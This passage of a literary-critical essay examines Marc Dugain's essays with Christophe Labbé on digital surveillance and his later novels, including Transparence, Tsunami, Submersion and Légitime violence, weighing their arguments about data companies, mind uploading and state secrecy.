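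Bauman and colleagues give the example of an analyst who moves outwards from a suspect with a hundred contacts. If the analyst follows the contacts of those contacts and then goes one step further, the search can take in 2,669,556 people. Even with the two-step limit that President Obama favoured in 2014, it covers 16,340. Nobody can read all these people's messages, so the analyst looks at a diagram of the connections and picks out what seems important. Bauman and colleagues regard this as intuition, which varies between analysts, rather than science. They think predictions about individuals rest on a speculative faith in systems for reading big data.

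Dugain and Labbé partly answer Bauman and colleagues with the idea of Big Mother. They also think that Orwell's picture is out of date, but conclude that the reality is worse. However, people can be "programmed" in their sense only if the predictions work, which Bauman and colleagues doubt. Dugain and Labbé would have had a stronger case if they had focused on the harm that bad predictions do. If a diagram wrongly connects a man to a terrorist, he has to clear himself of a suspicion that he may not know about.

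Alexandre makes a different objection, again to another book. He dislikes the term "big tech" because it suggests a uniform group of companies that have long been in charge and will stay there, and he cites the decline of Kodak, Nokia, BlackBerry and Yahoo. This criticism applies more to Dugain and Labbé than to Broca, since they give their companies a common plan as well as a common name. They were wrong to treat the companies as one actor, but they were right that the companies would last, as the four they singled out in 2016 are still among the largest in the world ten years later.

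The book found readers quickly and was in paperback by 2017. The publisher printed two press quotations with it. *Le Figaro littéraire* wrote that the book presents itself as the black book of the digital revolution, which describes its ambition but doesn't judge whether it succeeds. *Le Point* said readers would never look at their iPhone in the same way again, but Labbé worked for the magazine until the summer of 2016, so its praise was hardly independent.

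*L'homme nu* won the Prix lycéen "Lire l'économie", which French secondary-school pupils give to a book on economics, and this award is better evidence. These pupils had grown up with the services that the authors attack, so they were the readers most likely to find the warning exaggerated. The book was also Dugain's second success in schools, after *La Chambre des officiers*.

### *L'homme sans contact*

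In the sequel, *L'homme sans contact*, published six years later, Dugain and Labbé (2022) argue that digital civilisation is becoming more and more dictatorial, and that it depends on people having less and less contact with one another. *Sans contact* is also the French term for contactless payment. By 2022 the title had gained another meaning, after two years of the Covid-19 pandemic had moved much of work, school and shopping online.

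The new theme, loss of contact, fills a gap in the first book by addressing what people stop doing. *L'homme nu* is chiefly about what companies and agencies know about people, and a person could be thoroughly watched and still have a full social life. When a video call replaces a visit, or an app replaces a bank clerk, an exchange that would have left little trace passes through a company's machines. The company gains data, and the user loses someone who might have offered another view or some help. Isolation and surveillance then reinforce each other. The change of subject also shows in the defence ministry's library catalogue, which lists the first book under electronic surveillance and the right to privacy, and the second under digital society and human relations.

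The argument about isolation requires more care than the one about data, because distance does not always isolate people. A video call may replace a visit, but it may also provide contact where there would otherwise be none, for instance between a grandmother and her family abroad. Determining whether digital services reduce human contact overall requires evidence about how people spend their time, and the answer may differ between the young and the old.

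The sequel's second addition is closer to a revision of the earlier argument. It sets digital threats, cyberwar in particular, beside the policies of authoritarian states such as Russia. In *L'homme nu*, the danger came from American companies and American spies, and the dictatorship was new because it needed no visible force. Russia is an older kind of dictatorship, with prisons and an army, and its cyberattacks do not depend on a pact with Silicon Valley. It invaded Ukraine in the year the sequel appeared.

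Including Russia makes the authors' account more realistic but weakens the claim that Big Mother is worse than Big Brother. Snowden, for example, exposed US government surveillance and then took refuge from prosecution in Russia, which Alexandre calls one of the most repressive regimes in the world.

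## How does his fiction since 2019 treat technology and the state?

Since 2019 Dugain has published one novel about technology and three about the state, and the two subjects largely stay apart. In *Transparence* (2019), Dugain imagines a company that is about to control the whole digital sector, while the state appears mainly as the Icelandic police. The later novels are about French presidents and the court of Louis XIV. In *L'homme nu*, by contrast, the danger came from companies and secret services working together. (In between, Dugain also wrote *La Volonté* (2021), about his father.)

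### Endless

*Transparence* takes place in 2068, on a planet that has gone beyond global warming. Cassandre, a Frenchwoman, runs a small company in the wilds of Iceland. The company, also called Transparence, uses mass data to match couples and guarantees success, according to a 2019 notice in the hospital journal *Revue hospitalière de France*. Cassandre is finishing a much bigger project, a transhumanist programme called Endless that will move the human soul into an artificial body. Google is barely surviving. Then Cassandre is murdered in front of astonished walkers, and the local police accuse her of having arranged it herself.

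The matchmaking business takes up the idea in *L'homme nu* that a company able to predict behaviour can also steer it, but here the customers want to be steered. Customers happy with the partner the company finds have little reason to mind how much it knows about them, and such a service is harder to object to than a secret pact.

Dugain also assumes that the predictions work. In 2017 the psychologists Samantha Joel, Paul Eastwick and Eli Finkel gave a machine-learning program speed daters' answers to more than a hundred questions. The program could partly predict who would be choosy and who would be popular, but not which two people would take to each other. The result doesn't undermine the novel's premise, since people in 2068 will presumably leave behind far more data than a questionnaire holds, but it suggests that Cassandre's company would have to know an enormous amount before it could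 guarantee anything.

"Soul" is a religious word, but moving one would have to be a technical operation. Transhumanists more often talk about the mind, and they have proposed two main ways of moving it. One is to scan a brain in enough detail to reproduce its workings in a machine. The other is to rebuild a person from a record of what they have said and done, including their messages, photographs and purchases. Companies already sell chatbots that use the second method to imitate dead relatives.

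A matchmaking company would be better placed to try the second method, because it already has a model of each customer's tastes and habits. But messages and purchases mostly record what people show to others, so a copy made from them would lack whatever they had kept to themselves. Customers who hoped to survive intact would have a strong reason to hide nothing. They would deliberately give up far more than the "naked men" of Dugain and Labbé, who hand over their data for a free map or a smartwatch, mostly without noticing.

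It is not obvious that they would survive, because copying data, unlike transplanting a kidney, leaves the original where it was. The philosopher Derek Parfit described a similar case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A machine scans a traveller on Earth, destroys the body and builds an exact replica on Mars, which remembers stepping into the machine and feels sure it has survived. If the machine fails to destroy the original, there are two travellers, and they can hardly both be the person who stepped in.

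The murder raises the same problem. Police don't usually accuse a dead woman, so the accusations against Cassandre suggest that she, or something with her memories, may still exist. The murder also happens just as her company is preparing to sell Endless, and her return after a public killing would be an ideal advertisement for immortality.

### A company that might save the world

Gallimard, the novel's French publisher, asks in its summary whether Cassandre's little data start-up can save humanity. The question is surprising because Dugain also co-wrote *L'homme nu*, in which such companies want to remake people for their own ends. Cassandre seems to have a better purpose, or at least to run the only company whose product matches the scale of the disaster.

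Immortality in artificial bodies could help in a climate crisis, even though fewer deaths would mean more people on a damaged planet. An artificial body needs no farmland and could be built to stand heat that would kill a natural one. Someone who expects to be alive in three hundred years also has a selfish reason to care what the planet will be like then. The bodies would need electricity, but Iceland already makes almost all of its own from rivers and underground heat.

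In Greek legend, Cassandra foresees the fall of Troy and nobody believes her. Dugain and Labbé claimed roughly this position for themselves in 2016, when they warned the public about its telephones. In *Transparence*, Dugain gives the name to his heroine, the head of a data company. The essays have no equivalent of her, because in them the people who hold the data are the threat.

Good intentions would not make her company less powerful. In *La Malédiction d'Edgar*, Hoover's victims fear for their reputations, and a politician who no longer cared about office would have had less to fear from him, but few people ever stop caring whether they live. Somebody also has to decide who gets a new body, and everyone else will want to stay on good terms with that person, whether the test is money, luck or merit. Dugain's earlier term *emprise*, a hold over someone, fits this arrangement better than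 it fits the internet companies of 2016, because their users could at least close their accounts.

Dugain's choice of Google as the loser is pointed, because the real company had already entered the field in which he has it beaten. In 2012 it hired Ray Kurzweil, probably the best-known prophet of uploading the mind to a machine, and in 2013 it founded Calico, a company that studies ageing. *L'homme nu* treated the four internet giants as a single lasting power, so the novel is more realistic in letting one of them fail. But Google's fall does not break up the power that the essays criticise, because a new company is about to take over the entire sector, much as new predators replace the old ones after the fall of communism in *Une exécution ordinaire*.

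Nonnenmacher writes in his essay for Rentrée littéraire that Dugain's political thought reaches its philosophical maturity in the novel. He describes a future in which total transparency and algorithmic control have replaced every form of political freedom. He writes that someone who reveals everything "has nothing left to hide, but also nothing left to be".

Nonnenmacher's reading makes *Transparence* a straightforward continuation of *L'homme nu* and leaves out what is new in it. Endless is a promise that people can go on existing, possibly because they have revealed everything. Cassandre may be wrong about that, and Dugain may well think she is, but a novel in which a data company offers a way out of the climate crisis is more than a warning about data companies. The reading works better for the matchmaking, where people let a machine make one of the most personal decisions of their lives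 because it does so more successfully.

Gallimard's bookshop in Montreal has included the novel in a selection on artificial intelligence. The label fits only loosely, since Endless gives human minds artificial bodies, which does not require a machine that thinks for itself. The book also came out more than three years before ChatGPT, so it is a poor guide to what Dugain thinks of the AI systems people use now.

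### Presidents who write in secret

Dugain returned to present-day politics in *Tsunami* (2023), in which a French president tries to govern a country in crisis while dividing his love life between three women. His relations with the French swing between love and mistrust. He wants to carry out reforms but often hesitates.

The president narrates *Tsunami* himself, in a text he calls a chronicle rather than memoirs. He does not intend to publish it in his lifetime and is making no arrangements for anyone to publish it after his death. Readers therefore know only what he chooses to write down, whereas readers of the *L'Emprise* trilogy knew more than any one politician in it.

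Compromising affairs threaten the president, as they threatened everyone in the trilogy, but according to the publisher he alone holds the key to them. He seems to have more control than Launay or Lubiack over what others can learn about him. A customer of Transparence, by contrast, has given a company everything it needs to know.

Publishers called *Transparence* a novel of "anticipation", the French term for fiction about the future, and the same label has been applied to *Tsunami*. The Paris café Les Deux Magots, whose literary prize Dugain had won with his first novel, used it to advertise his presentation of the book there on 22 May 2023. The café's notice, *Writers' Monday with Marc Dugain*, also calls the book a brilliant reflection on power, but it was written to promote the event. The novel must be set in the very near future, since its institutions are those of today.

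Technology plays no part in the plot as the publisher and the French defence ministry's library describe it. The closest theme is the pressure of the media. Nonnenmacher says the president is trying to create meaning in a media-saturated world, and interprets the wave in the title as a disorientation that swamps every ideology. This concern with too much being said in public differs from that of the essays, which were about information that companies and agencies collect in private.

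*Submersion*, published on 2 April 2026, returns to the Élysée, the presidential palace, for another president's confession. This time he admits that he was beaten "before the game had even begun". According to Albin Michel, forces inside and outside France are besieging its democracy in a new international situation, and the president will do anything to save it, "even the unthinkable". The title, like that of the earlier novel, refers to water coming over the land, as *submersion* is the French term for coastal flooding.

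The publisher does not connect any of these forces with digital companies or surveillance, and it does not name a foreign country. Even so, the threat from abroad brings the novel closer to *L'homme sans contact*, with its authoritarian states, than to *L'homme nu*. The president may also be a danger, because a man who will do the unthinkable to protect democracy may damage it. He tells the story, so readers have to judge his reasons from his own account.

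### Informers under Louis XIV

Between the two presidential novels, Dugain published *Légitime violence* (2025), set in a time when people did all the surveillance. It retells the story of the marquise de Brinvilliers, a real noblewoman beheaded in 1676 for poisoning her father and brothers. The title echoes the sociologist Max Weber's definition of the state by its claim to a monopoly on the legitimate use of force.

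The marquise wants to escape a world of arranged marriages and male control. Her lover Sainte-Croix, an alchemist, experiments with poisons. She also becomes close to a Protestant countess, Madame de Warnens, who turns out to be an agent of the Netherlands. A young man called Briancourt is both a children's tutor and an informer for the *prévôt* of Paris, a senior royal official who is also the marquise's father. Because Briancourt is a lover as well as a spy, his position is dangerous and his reports are hard to trust.

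Nonnenmacher calls the surveillance of the court the model for an "algorithmic panopticon", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could watch every cell. He also sees Louis XIV as a forerunner of today's president. These are a critic's comparisons, and the publisher claims only that the novel is disturbingly modern.

The comparison is strongest on consent. Louis remembers the Fronde, the revolt that drove him from château to château as a child, so he keeps the great nobles away from real responsibility and surrounds himself with a splendour that everybody wants to share. Nonnenmacher draws here on the sociologist Norbert Elias, who argued that the nobles lost their military and financial power and received honours and rank in return. They came to court, despite being constantly observed there, because they could not risk missing what the king gave out. Dugain does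 not romanticize what they got. Briancourt walks for half an hour through the corridors of a royal château to find one apartment, and the higher he climbs, the colder and shabbier it gets. A person who stays on a social network because everyone else is there has made a similar bargain.

The comparison works less well for surveillance. An informer can watch only one household at a time, and he decides what to pass on. He may take a bribe, bear a grudge or, like Briancourt, fall in love. The data collection in *L'homme nu* doesn't need an informer, so the *prévôt*'s tutor is much closer to one of Hoover's agents than to a smartphone.

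The ending is mostly about how the state handles what it has found out. According to the defence ministry library's summary of Dugain's novel, the marquise is convicted after a meticulous investigation. This is accurate but incomplete. She did poison her father and brothers, but La Reynie, the head of the Paris police, also learns that the valet La Chaussée tried to poison the king on Madame de Warnens's behalf. He decides that revealing a plot he cannot trace to its source would do more harm than good, so he offers La Chaussée a bargain. If the valet confesses to the three family murders and accepts that the marquise wanted the inheritance, La Reynie will ignore the attempt on the king and the poisoning of a prelate, and La Chaussée will hang without being tortured first.

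La Reynie serves the king by keeping the most important thing he has learned out of the record, whereas Hoover gained power by holding on to everything he learned. The bargain also keeps out the marquise's real motive, which was revenge on the father and brothers who had abused her. It protects the financier Pennautier, who used the prelate's death to refill the treasury and enrich himself, and whom the king needs to fund his war. Louis wants the chosen culprits dealt with quickly.

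Madame de Warnens escapes the investigation. A few years later, the king revokes the Edict of Nantes, which had given French Protestants the right to worship, and his dragoons kill her as she tries to cross into Switzerland.
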